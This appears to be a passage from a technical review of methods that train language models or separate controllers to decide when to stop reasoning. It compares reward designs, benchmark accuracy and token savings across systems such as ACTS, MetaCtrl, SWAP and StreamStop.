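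The first term lets a model lengthen its answer without penalty, up to the second term's limits, if it lengthens its trace by the same amount, whether or not the extra reasoning is useful. When Zeng and colleagues trained on conversation alone with the penalty, answers and traces both grew sharply after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. Growth was steady only when the training mixture also contained questions whose answers a verifier could check.

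## Training a separate controller to continue, shorten or stop

Most of the methods so far train the reasoner. Training a separate controller leaves the reasoner unchanged, but the controller can still learn to stop too early, and it adds computation.

### The decision problem

The background section introduced two systems with a separate controller, ACTS (Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering) by Xia and colleagues and MetaCtrl by Wen and colleagues. In both, the controller acts at paragraph breaks, and the whole run gets a single reward after a program checks the final answer.

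The ACTS controller takes as input the question, every earlier step and action, and the percentage of a token budget that remains. The user has to supply the budget. MetaCtrl's controller receives the question and the trace but no budget, so it has to learn from the reward alone how much reasoning is worthwhile.

The timing of the calls affects both accuracy and response length. When Wen and colleagues called the controller at transition words instead of paragraph breaks, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 71.2%. Calling it every 300 tokens made responses longer than using no controller, and almost three times as long on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This may be partly because a fixed interval can interrupt the reasoner in the middle of a sentence.

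Both systems update the controller only on the tokens it wrote. The probability of a whole run is a product of two parts:

P(run) = (product of the controller's action probabilities) × (product of the reasoner's text probabilities)

Training adjusts the controller's weights, and the reasoner's probabilities don't depend on them, so the reasoner's tokens should contribute nothing to the update. The software has to enforce this with a mask, because the controller is itself a language model with the reasoner's text in its context. Without the mask, training would push the controller to imitate the reasoner's text from successful runs, and the reasoner's many tokens would outweigh the controller's few. Both teams also had the reasoner always pick its most probable next token during training, so that differences between rollouts came from the controller's choices.

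### Charging for giving up

The ACTS reward depends on whether the answer is right and on b, the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the run went over:

right answer: 1 + α · min(b, 0)

wrong answer: −α|b|

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.5 and ignore deviations of up to 10% of the budget. Right answers lose reward only for exceeding the budget, while wrong answers also lose reward for leaving some of it unused.

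Unused budget is penalized because penalizing only overruns would reward the controller for giving up. Suppose the budget is 5,000 tokens and the question is hard. The controller can stop after 1,000 tokens with a 10% chance of a right answer, or continue to 8,000 with a 35% chance. Continuing overruns the budget by 60%, which brings a penalty of 0.3, more than the 0.25 increase in the chance of a right answer.

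| Average reward | Stop at 1,000 tokens | Continue to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for overrunning only | **0.10** | 0.05 |
| Charge for unused budget as well | −0.26 | **0.05** |

With only the first penalty, the controller gets a higher reward by stopping, even though continuing would more than triple its chance of a right answer. Adding the second penalty makes continuing the better choice. Stopping early is then better only if the current answer is very likely to be right.

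With this remedy, the reward encourages the controller to use the whole budget on questions the reasoner cannot solve, because stopping at 1,000 tokens brings a penalty of 0.4 and using the full 5,000 brings none. The reward also gives all correct answers within the budget the same score. How many tokens ACTS saves therefore depends largely on how tight a budget the user sets.

Before reinforcement learning, Xia and colleagues taught the controller by imitation. They divided DeepSeek-R1's traces into steps, and another model labelled each step's strategy and opening phrase. They treated the length of each trace as its budget, then made copies in which the trace ended with up to 40% of the budget left. This gave 17,277 examples. For reinforcement learning, they paired the controller with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

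The next table shows the effect of the charge for unused budget on AIME 2024, averaged over five runs of the test.

| Budget | Imitation only | Full reward | No charge for unused budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3%, 3,248 tokens | 29.3%, 3,366 | 31.3%, 3,033 |
| 4,998 | 38.0%, 5,403 | 42.7%, 5,451 | 38.0%, 4,549 |
| 7,498 | 52.0%, 7,238 | 51.3%, 6,711 | 42.7%, 5,463 |
| 9,997 | 56.7%, 8,693 | 60.0%, 8,200 | 46.7%, 5,550 |
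| 12,497 | 59.3%, 10,174 | 58.0%, 10,012 | 42.0%, 5,814 |

Without the penalty, the controller's token use levels off at about 5,500, however large the budget. With a budget of 9,997 tokens, it scores 46.7%, compared with 60.0% under the full reward. It also scores 10 points less than the controller that had no reinforcement learning.

At nearly equal length, however, both controllers scored 42.7%, the full-reward controller with 5,451 tokens and the other with 5,463. The charge leads the controller to use a larger budget when it has one, but there is no sign that it makes each token more useful.

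Compared with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner on its own, ACTS raised AIME accuracy from 51.3% to 60.0% with 37% fewer tokens. On MATH-500 it cut tokens by 57%, but accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.2%. Xia and colleagues chose these budgets after trying a range of them on the same benchmarks. The 60.0% is also the best of the five AIME results above, so it probably overstates the accuracy a user would get.

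The same controller worked with reasoners it had not trained with. On Qwen3-8B, token use fell by 20–37% and accuracy by 0.2 to 2.7 points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 18.2% to 30.1%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so many of the original traces probably ended without a usable answer. Much of the gain may come from getting the reasoner to answer at all.

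### MetaCtrl: a bonus for short right answers

MetaCtrl has four actions, which Wen and colleagues call "continue", "fast think" (reason more concisely), "skip think" and "stop think". It has no budget to enforce. Even "stop think" only prompts the reasoner for a brief conclusion, so the controller never cuts a trace off in mid-sentence.

The reward uses a correct-only length term:

right answer: c + λe

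wrong answer: w

where e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min), and the maximum and minimum come from the right answers in the group. By default c is 1, w is −1 and λ is 0.5. Right answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens therefore earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. As with Kimi k1.5's formula, a small difference in length can be worth the full bonus when a group's lengths are close, but without division by the standard deviation it still counts for less than the difference between right and wrong.

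Training the controller made the reasoning longer. The untrained controller chose "fast think" 87% of the time on the hardest MATH-500 problems and "continue" less than 1% of the time. After training it chose "continue" 77% of the time. On validation questions, average length rose from about 1,100 tokens to 1,550 and accuracy from about 79% to 87%. A reasoner usually starts training too verbose and the length term makes it briefer, but this controller started out intervening too much, and the reward for correctness trained it to let the reasoner continue.

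General-purpose models made the same mistake when Wen and colleagues prompted them to act as the controller. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna this way reduced accuracy on the AMC mathematics competition from 73.5% without a controller to 53.0%. Accuracy was 74.7% with MetaCtrl's controller, which has only 4 billion parameters. Being good at solving problems evidently doesn't make a model good at judging when another model should stop.

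Wen and colleagues trained the controller with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner and applied it to other reasoners without retraining. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond.

| Reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Average reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, used in training | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
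| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

The controller also transferred to a reasoner built on Llama and to programming, although it was trained only on math questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-14B improved from 72.6% to 74.7% with a third fewer tokens.

The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains. Wen and colleagues took the results for the reasoners alone from earlier papers, in which the reasoner always picks its most probable next token. There, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores 85.2% on MATH-500 with 2,857 tokens, and MetaCtrl raises the score to 88.0%. But Xia and colleagues, who sampled tokens at random in the usual way, measured the same model at 92.6% with 4,339 tokens. Compared with that baseline, MetaCtrl uses fewer tokens but scores 4.6 percentage points lower.

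In Wen and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, MetaCtrl scored 56.7% and ACTS scored 36.7%, with about 5,900 tokens each. This comparison is also not decisive, because they gave ACTS a budget of 5,000 tokens, well below the budget at which Xia and colleagues obtained 60.0% with it. Comparing MetaCtrl's reward settings casts doubt on its own score too.

### Predicting length from the reward settings

Wen and colleagues trained MetaCtrl with five combinations of c, w and λ. For a reward of this kind, the break-even accuracy ratio derived earlier is (c − w) / (c + λ − w). This is the fraction of its accuracy that the system must keep for the shortest reasoning to receive as much reward as the longest.

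| c, w, λ | Ratio | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 0.67 | 82.0%, 1,284 tokens | 59.0%, 2,053 | 30.7%, 4,626 | 40.9%, 1,968 | 37.5%, 1,463 |
| 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 85.8%, 1,553 | 71.1%, 2,545 | 40.7%, 5,013 | 45.9%, 2,590 | 36.9%, 1,998 |
| 1, −1, 0.5 (default) | 0.80 | 88.0%, 1,644 | 74.7%, 3,036 | **56.7%**, 5,899 | 52.3%, 2,965 | 42.4%, 2,234 |
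| 1.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 88.8%, 1,739 | 76.1%, 3,175 | 40.7%, 6,261 | 52.3%, 3,092 | 43.4%, 2,789 |
| 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.86 | 90.8%, 1,921 | 77.6%, 4,162 | 44.0%, 8,106 | 53.3%, 3,870 | 37.9%, 4,818 |

On all five benchmarks, the higher the ratio, the longer the reasoning. The same five controllers were used on all five benchmarks, so the matching orders count as one result, but five settings would fall into a given order by chance only once in 120 times.

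A developer can therefore use the ratio to choose settings before training. Three of the settings have the same bonus (0.5) and the same penalty for a wrong answer (−1), but they produce different lengths because the reward for a right answer differs. The length depends on the bonus relative to the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Raising c by 0.5 has the same effect as lowering w by 0.5, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

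The ratio gives the order of the lengths, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy the system will lose. At a ratio of 0.67, the reward would have allowed the system to lose a third of its right answers on MATH-500, but accuracy fell only from 85.2% without a controller to 82.0%.

Accuracy rises with the ratio on MATH-500, AMC and, apart from one tie, OlympiadBench. On GPQA Diamond it peaks at a ratio of 0.83 and then drops, consistent with the intermediate peaks that Nohara and colleagues found. AIME 2024 fits neither pattern, with accuracy of 56.7% at the default setting and 40.7% at the settings on either side.

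The default score may come from a different number of test runs than the other four. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and 56.7% is 17 of them, so the default score could come from a single run. The other four scores could not, because 40.7%, for example, would be 12.2 problems. All four fit averages over five runs, but Wen and colleagues don't state the number of runs. If the default controller's real accuracy were about 41%, a single run would get at least 17 problems right at most 6% of the time. The chance would be higher if the team chose the default setting partly for its results.

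If the default setting's real accuracy is close to that of the neighbouring settings, MetaCtrl does no better on AIME than ACTS, which scored 42.7% with 5,451 tokens in Xia and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues argue for the default because it is the only setting that beats the unaided reasoner on all five benchmarks, and that would no longer be true.

### What the controller costs

Token counts can hide how much computation the controller uses, because they count tokens from large and small models equally. The ACTS controller has 4 billion parameters, so each token it writes takes about 2.7 times as much arithmetic as a token from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner. Xia and colleagues estimate that with reasoners of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ACTS needs about 74% of the computation of the reasoner alone. With the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, it needs about 99%, even though it cuts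 the token count by 38–64%.

Their estimate counts only the tokens that each model generates and leaves out the work the controller does to read the trace. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating one, although hardware can process many input tokens at once. A 4-billion-parameter controller that reads everything a 7-billion-parameter reasoner writes adds about 57% to the reasoner's arithmetic, which could cancel the whole saving.

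Users may care more about time than about the amount of computation, and the results for time are better. Wen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and MetaCtrl's controller together on a single GPU. The average time per question fell from 32 seconds to 16 on MATH-500, and from 81 seconds to 22 on GPQA Diamond. In ACTS, the two models together generated tokens almost as fast as the reasoner alone on the same eight GPUs (within 1% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model), and they finished sooner because they needed fewer tokens.

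Neither reward penalizes calls to the controller. MetaCtrl's length term counts only the reasoner's tokens. Between 62% and 87% of its controller's decisions were to continue unchanged, and each of these took a call to a 4-billion-parameter model. A smaller controller would use less compute, but when Wen and colleagues trained the controller from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, responses were longer on every benchmark and accuracy was lower on most.

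### Controllers that direct several models

An orchestrator is a controller that directs several models or tools instead of a single reasoner. It selects which one runs next and what input to give it, and decides when to end the run. Puppeteer, by Dang, Qian and colleagues, trains an orchestrator while the models under it stay frozen. The reward combines the quality of the result with a penalty for computation.

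A penalty of this kind encourages the orchestrator to finish sooner, but it doesn't explicitly train the decision to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works up to May 4, 2026. Some train orchestrators to decide when to start another agent, which agent to give a task, how agents communicate or how to combine their results. Zhang found none that explicitly trains the decision to stop. The systems ended a run when an outside signal indicated success, or after a fixed number of steps. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the survey may have missed such a system.

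Zhang suggested adding a stop action and training it on the result minus its cost. In November, Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, published a formulation of this kind. At each decision, their orchestrator either calls a worker and chooses which earlier outputs it may read, or stops. It maximises

E[R − λ · (total cost of the calls)]

where R is the score of the final result, between 0 and 1. This is the fixed price per token from earlier, with calls to whole models in place of single tokens.

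Judging each decision separately can fail here, much as looking only one step ahead does in a single trace. In Liu and Xiong's experiments, calling an "analyst" model alone lowered accuracy on every benchmark, but calling it after an "evidence finder", which retrieves the relevant passage, raised accuracy. A method that credits each decision as if the others stayed fixed would never choose the analyst.

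Their method, IAPO, adds a term for pairs of decisions. If an update makes each of two decisions 50% more likely, the pair becomes 125% more likely, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Adding the two changes gives only 100%, and the missing 25 percentage points are the interaction. The interaction is negligible for very small updates, where the usual method is accurate, but matters for large ones. IAPO also tests each proposed update on new runs and accepts it only if a statistical lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

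Without the interaction term, accuracy fell by 17 points on MBPP and 7 on HumanEval, two programming benchmarks. The orchestrator never learned to test and repair a program, because testing helps only once there is a program to test.

Liu and Xiong trained orchestrators with two penalties, 0.0023 and 0.031 per thousand tokens. A single run used 5,100 to 11,500 tokens at the lower penalty and 1,000 to 5,600 at the higher one. They then gave both orchestrators about the same total number of tokens to spend on repeated runs, and settled mathematics and reading questions by a vote over the runs. The higher penalty gave better results on GSM8K (85.1% against 81.8%) and MATH (54.3% against 48.6%), because shorter runs left room for more votes. It gave worse results on both programming benchmarks and on DROP, a reading test (66.1% against 74.2%). The best penalty for a single run may therefore be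 too low for a system that votes over many runs.

These experiments provide little evidence about learned stopping. The orchestrator could make at most five decisions, and Liu and Xiong's main ablation removed the interaction term but kept the stop action. The orchestrator's input was only an embedding of the task (a numerical summary) and a few flags about the state of the run, so it had little information about whether the latest answer was good enough. It may have mostly learned a good order in which to call the workers.

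### Learning from recorded runs

ACTS, MetaCtrl and IAPO learn from runs that the controller itself steers. It takes less computation to record runs first and then train the controller on the recordings, as *AutoCRAT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) do. AutoCRAT learns which settings accompanied good runs, while GainCtrl predicts how much a run can still improve.

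AutoCRAT's controller is a small network that takes statistics of the decoding process as input. At natural breaks in the text, it picks one of four temperatures, which set how random the next tokens are. It also picks one of five limits on reasoning, from 0 to 4,096 tokens. If the reasoning has already passed the chosen limit, it ends.

For training, Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on 981 problems with each of the 20 fixed combinations of settings. They scored every run as

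score = A − λ · (standardized token cost)

and trained the controller to prefer settings from higher-scoring runs. The token cost is standardized within each problem, so a price per token depends on how much the lengths happened to vary, as it does when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

On Qwen3-4B, the controller raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 71.2% at the recommended temperature to 73.2%, and cut length from 1,941 tokens to 982. It also transferred to three other reasoners, with gains of about two points. Most of the accuracy gain seems to depend on controlling the temperature. A version that controlled only the reasoning limit saved as many tokens, but scored slightly below the recommended setting on all three benchmarks where Luo and colleagues tested it.

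One baseline looks odd because the same model averaged 251 tokens on GSM8K at temperature 0 and 2,189 at the recommended 0.6. Temperature alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

The recordings also limit what AutoCRAT can learn. Each run kept the same settings throughout, so the training data doesn't show the effect of changing them partway, as the controller does in use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also describe false convergence, in which the reasoner produces fluent but wrong reasoning with little uncertainty, which leads the controller to stop.

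GainCtrl works on agents that use tools and can make several attempts at a task, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. The system keeps the best result from all attempts. At fixed checkpoints, a predictor estimates

gain = E[max(Y − r, 0)]

where Y is the score that the current attempt can still reach and r is the best score so far. If the predicted gain is no higher than a threshold, the attempt ends and a new one begins.

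The system keeps its best result so far, so a worse attempt doesn't lower its score. Suppose the best score so far is 0.6, and the current attempt has a 20% chance of reaching 0.9 and an 80% chance of ending at 0.3. The attempt's average outcome is 0.42, which is below 0.6, but the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. An ordinary reasoning trace lacks this protection, because further reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and usually no score is available to show which answer to keep.

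To set GainCtrl's threshold, the developer chooses how much quality loss to allow. Zhao and colleagues replayed recorded attempts with many thresholds and chose the one that used the fewest tokens while keeping the loss on validation tasks within that limit. With a limit of 2% and up to 15 attempts, token use fell by 37–73% across nine combinations of model and environment. On the test tasks, the loss exceeded 2% in six of the nine combinations and reached 4.5% in one. A developer who needs to keep the loss below a fixed level should therefore set the limit lower than that level.

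GainCtrl's predictor, a collection of decision trees, takes about 10 milliseconds per checkpoint on one CPU thread, far less overhead than a 4-billion-parameter controller adds. Changing GainCtrl's trade-off between quality and computation also requires only a new threshold, whereas Wen and colleagues had to retrain MetaCtrl for each of their five reward settings.

The threshold does not depend on how many tokens the rest of the attempt will take, so the same rule applies to an attempt with an expected gain of 0.06 whether it needs another 1,000 tokens or 20,000. The optimal stopping rule would compare the expected gain with the number of tokens needed to obtain it, so also predicting the remaining length might save more tokens.

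## Whether a reward on the whole trace can teach where to stop

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the advantage of a 5,000-token trace doesn't identify which token should have been the last. Training can still teach the model where to stop by comparing rollouts. If rollouts that stop early get higher rewards than those that continue, training makes the end-of-thinking token more likely at the points where they stopped. But the signal about stopping is noisy, because the rollouts also differ in thousands of other tokens, which training makes more or less likely based on the same rewards.

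For this reason, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) assigns credit to whole reasoning steps rather than single tokens, which it treats as too fine a unit for learning from sparse rewards. MetaCtrl and ACTS also use one reward per run, but apply it only to the controller's few decisions.

### Finding the point where the model has the answer

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, argue that no whole-trace reward can teach a model where to stop. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an estimate of the model's internal confidence levelled off at a median of about 1,650 tokens, while the median length of the same traces was about 3,700. Both medians exclude the 13% of traces, mostly long ones, in which confidence never levelled off. On their development problems, later reasoning turned a right answer wrong 21.0% of the time and a wrong answer right 5.1% of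 the time. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%.

The confidence estimate is not safe to train on, because the model can give a high probability to the first token of the right answer before it has worked anything out. Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore use a forced-answer test in which, like Ehab and colleagues, they cut the trace, make the model answer without further reasoning, and grade the result. The earliest cut that gives a right answer is the forced-answer point, and everything after it could in principle be removed. On problems from the AMC competition, the model answered correctly 86% of the time when its trace was cut where its confidence levelled off, and 16% with no reasoning.

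The test needs the correct answer, so it can guide training but can't be used to decide when a deployed model should stop. A model can also pass it by guessing. If a model had an independent 10% chance of guessing right at each of ten early cuts, the test would place the forced-answer point too early in 65% of traces. Real guesses from the same trace are not independent, but requiring several right answers in a row would still be safer.

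### Length rewards that mostly trimmed long traces

Jayabahu and Adeleke then trained the model with GRPO to stop sooner. One run used a simple length penalty. Others gave each problem its own token budget, which started at the median length of the model's correct answers and shrank towards the forced-answer point. The table shows results on AMC.

| Training | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens |
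|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 6,280 |
| Simple length penalty | 80.3% | 5,911 |
| Budget per problem, best run | 83.0% | 5,996 |
| Budget per problem, all the training data | 79.2% | 6,264 |

During training, the budgets had seemed to work. They shrank by 30–60%, and shorter right answers almost always received higher advantages. But the trained model still reasoned for about as long as before, and under the simple penalty the median trace grew from 4,100 tokens to 4,414. Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute the saving to the 6.6% of rollouts in which the model became confident and then went on to give a wrong answer. In those rollouts, the reasoning after the point where it became confident shrank by 64%.

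They also point out that confidence still levelled off at about 1,650 tokens after every run. But we would expect the same from a model that had learned to stop on time, since it would reach the answer at the same point and write less afterwards.

Training the model to reproduce its own correct traces, cut shortly after the forced-answer point, did no better. The tokens that end the reasoning made up only 0.34% of the training loss, and traces did not get shorter. Giving those tokens a weight of 10 shortened traces by 49% but lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points.

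### Training the stop through the model's activations

Their alternative uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They computed a halt vector from traces with right answers by subtracting the average activation before the model had settled on its answer from the average afterward. Adding a little of this vector at layer 18 while the model wrote shortened the median trace by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 56% because the vector also pushed the model to stop before it had an answer.

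They then trained the model's lower layers to produce this shift themselves, reaching full strength at the forced-answer point, and to leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The training used 24 problems and no reinforcement learning. On five test sets, reasoning became 20–24% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. The same training with a random vector made AMC traces 3% longer. The cuts were larger on problems with more removable reasoning (correlation 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.85).

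Some of this saving also comes from the longest traces. On AIME 2024, the share of runs that failed to finish reasoning within the 16,000-token cap fell from 31% to 6%. If the additional 25% of runs that now finish end at around 8,000 tokens, they account for about 2,000 of the 2,515 tokens saved per attempt.

Jayabahu and Adeleke concede that a well-tuned length penalty trades off length and accuracy at least as well as the method does. The advantages they claim for the method are that it adapts to each problem and needs no reinforcement learning.

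### How far the negative result extends

That concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that whole-trace rewards can only trim the longest traces. Their own penalty saved 5.9%, but they quote savings of 27–36% for Arora and Zanette's penalty. The DLER team's hard length limit shortened the same 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 69% without reducing accuracy.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also tested this model after training with Laser-D, another whole-trace reward. Its average length on MATH-500 fell from 3,743 tokens to 1,961, and its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.5%. Ordinary traces must have become shorter, because runaway traces can't explain the whole reduction. In Jayabahu and Adeleke's tests, 3% of the original model's MATH-500 runs did not finish within the cap. If 3% had run to Li and colleagues'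 higher limit of 32,768 tokens, they would have contributed about 980 tokens to the average, which fell by 1,782.

Systems trained on whole-trace rewards also learn to shorten their reasoning more on problems that need less of it. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a whole-trace penalty, length fell by 68% on MATH-500 and by 50% on AIME 2024. Arora and Zanette's penalty had a similar effect, and MetaCtrl's controller lets its reasoner write over three times as much on AIME as on MATH-500.

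None of this proves that these models stop when they have the answer. They may just write less on questions that look easy. One could test this by measuring whether a successful length penalty also cuts the most from the traces with the most removable reasoning. Jayabahu and Adeleke compared their correlation of 0.70 only with the 0.11 from an artificial cut of constant size. In their runs, several rewards failed on one model, possibly because the pressure was too weak or the training too short. Testing the general claim would require more models and a penalty that works.

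### Giving each stopping point its own reward

*S-GRPO* (2025) uses forced answers in training. It takes one full trace, cuts it at several random points and has the model answer at each. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the earliest right answer earns 1, each later right answer earns half as much as the one before, and wrong answers earn 0. Like Dr. GRPO, S-GRPO does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Here is an example with a trace of 2,000 tokens.

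| Answer after | Result | Reward | Advantage | Total credit for the preceding 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | Wrong | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | Right | 1 | +0.56 | +0.44 |
| 1,500 tokens | Right | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| 2,000 tokens | Right | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The last column adds up the advantages of every version that contains those 500 tokens, ignoring GRPO's division by length. Training reinforces the stretch that produced the answer and discourages the reasoning after it. A single reward for the full trace would have reinforced or discouraged all four stretches equally.

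*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., 2026) avoids the extra generation by using answers the model states along the way. Its method, DASH, splits the trace at each stated answer. A stretch between two answers gets positive credit if it ends in a right answer and negative credit if it ends in a wrong one. The negative credit grows as the stretch continues, and the model earns less each time it repeats the same right answer.

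Adding DASH to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.0% to 57.5%, and adding it to Dr. GRPO raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%. On AIME 2025, however, Dr. GRPO scored 50.3% without DASH and 47.5% with it. DASH is designed more for accuracy than brevity, and Lee, Dai and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as longer but more productive. Its most important component was a change to the whole-trace reward that gave partial credit to traces that found the right answer and then lost it. Without this change, DASH with GRPO averaged 54.6%.

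### Penalizing the steps that contribute least

Li and colleagues charge for length step by step, in a method called SWAP. It divides the trace into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each, measures the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A step's gain is the rise in that number. If a right answer is longer than the median right answer in its group, the total penalty is

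P = λ(L − L_median) / L_median

and each step receives a share proportional to exp(−gain/τ), where τ sets how sharply the shares differ.

Suppose a right answer has three steps and 1,050 tokens, the median is 700, and λ and τ are both 1. P is then 0.5. If the gains are 2, 0 and 0, the useful step gets a penalty of 0.03 and the others get 0.23 each. SWAP also rewards a step for raising the log-probability above its previous best. Each token receives the total for its own step and all later ones, so an early step can earn credit for later progress.

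The ablation used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The averages cover six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward | Length penalty | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 83.4%, 4,777 tokens | 42.3%, 9,988 tokens |
| Correctness | On the whole trace | 79.5%, 1,534 | 42.6%, 5,146 |
| Step progress | None | 79.9%, 1,526 | 40.9%, 5,205 |
| Correctness and step progress | None | 85.7%, 2,594 | 45.7%, 6,613 |
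| Correctness and step progress | Fixed amount per step | 83.7%, 1,276 | 42.7%, 2,930 |
| Correctness and step progress | Excess length, shared equally | 86.4%, 2,064 | 46.3%, 5,499 |
| Correctness and step progress | Excess length, shared by gain (SWAP) | 86.5%, 1,597 | 46.5%, 4,367 |

On MATH-500, SWAP scored seven points higher than the whole-trace penalty at almost the same length. Distributing the penalty according to gain instead of equally cut token use by 21% on average but hardly changed accuracy, so SWAP's higher accuracy seems to come mainly from the progress reward.

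It could also come from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the table has no run trained on correctness alone. Li and colleagues included such a run on Qwen3-14B. Plain GRPO averaged 77.4% accuracy with 6,975 tokens, and SWAP averaged 77.6% with 4,324. On that model, step-level credit saved many tokens but added little accuracy.

To check whether the gains identify useful steps, the team deleted single steps from correct traces and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points after deleting a high-scoring step, 5.5 after a random one and 1.3 after a low-scoring one. But on hard problems, where the model had less than a 25% chance of success, including a low-scoring step still raised that chance by 14 points, compared with 29 for a high-scoring step. A penalty that falls mostly on low-scoring steps may therefore discourage useful exploration.

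### A learned score for conciseness

A token count can't distinguish a long necessary calculation from repetition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, train a model to judge the difference. A 72-billion-parameter model scored concise and padded solutions from 0.1 to 1 for repetition, irrelevant steps and wordiness, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned to predict the scores from about 66,000 examples. The reward in training is

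reward = A × [1 + αc(s + d)]

where c is the conciseness score, s falls from 1 to 0.37 over the course of training, and d rises from 1 to 2.72 with the group's success rate. Wrong answers earn nothing. When the team simply added the score to the reward instead, the correctness reward on validation questions fell by 9.8%.

The conciseness bonus is large. With α at 1, as in the main experiment, a right answer to an easy question early in training earns about 4.3 if it scores 0.9 for conciseness and 2.9 if it scores 0.5. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore make up for losing about a third of right answers.

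Training didn't go that far. On five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B trained with this score averaged 42.5% accuracy with 597 tokens, compared with 39.3% and 745 tokens under plain GRPO and 35.9% and 424 tokens with Kimi k1.5's length reward. The gain over GRPO came from GPQA Diamond and from AMC, where the model solved 22 of 40 problems instead of 17. Accuracy on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench fell by about two points. The score is still one number for the whole trace, so it can discourage padding but doesn't mark where the padding began.

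### Learning from every possible exit

If the training data includes the result of stopping at every point, the controller doesn't have to find good stopping points by trial. *StreamStop*, the system in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, decides when an agent has reasoned enough to act, for example in a simulated online shop. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reads the reasoner's trace, and a small network called the stop head turns the result into a probability of stopping. Training changes only the stop head and leaves both the reasoner and the model that reads its trace frozen.

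The StreamStop team recorded full traces and had the reasoner choose an action after every 16 tokens. Stopping at checkpoint t earns γ^t if the action matches the one chosen after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the chance of a match is ρ₁ at checkpoint t₁ and ρ₂ at a later checkpoint t₂, waiting is worthwhile when

(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ

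With γ = 0.99, waiting ten checkpoints (160 tokens) multiplies the reward by 0.904, so the chance of a match must rise by a factor of 1.106 to make up for it.

| Chance of a match now | Chance needed after 160 more tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 0.50 | 0.553 |
| 0.80 | 0.885 |
| 0.95 | Over 1, so stop |

A fixed penalty per token would make the required gain the same in every row. Under a discount, the required gain is very small when the chance is low, so the controller has almost no incentive to give up on a hard decision.

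Let p_t be the probability of stopping on reaching checkpoint t, and q_t the probability that the run ends there, which is p_t times the probability of having continued at every earlier checkpoint. If y_t is 1 for a matching action and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

J = Σ q_t γ^t y_t

Suppose a trace has three checkpoints, only the last two actions match, and the head stops with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The run ends at the three checkpoints with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, respectively, so J is 0.79. Never stopping at the first checkpoint would raise J to 0.985. Training calculates such effects directly, without sampling stopping decisions. It also rewards waiting when the next action is still wrong but a later one is right, which a rule that looks only one step ahead would miss.

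With Qwen3.8-27B as the reasoner, StreamStop succeeded on 42.8% of WebShop tasks using 3,464 reasoning tokens per episode. Full reasoning succeeded on 43.0% using 5,945 tokens, and a fixed limit per decision succeeded on 39.0% using 3,348. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, the same reasoner did no better with StreamStop (49.2% with 21,665 tokens) than with a fixed limit (50.1% with 12,562).

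The full trace can also end in a wrong decision. If later reasoning replaces a good decision with a bad one, labels based on matching the full trace train the controller to keep reasoning until it reaches the bad one. The team reduces this risk by training only on successful episodes.

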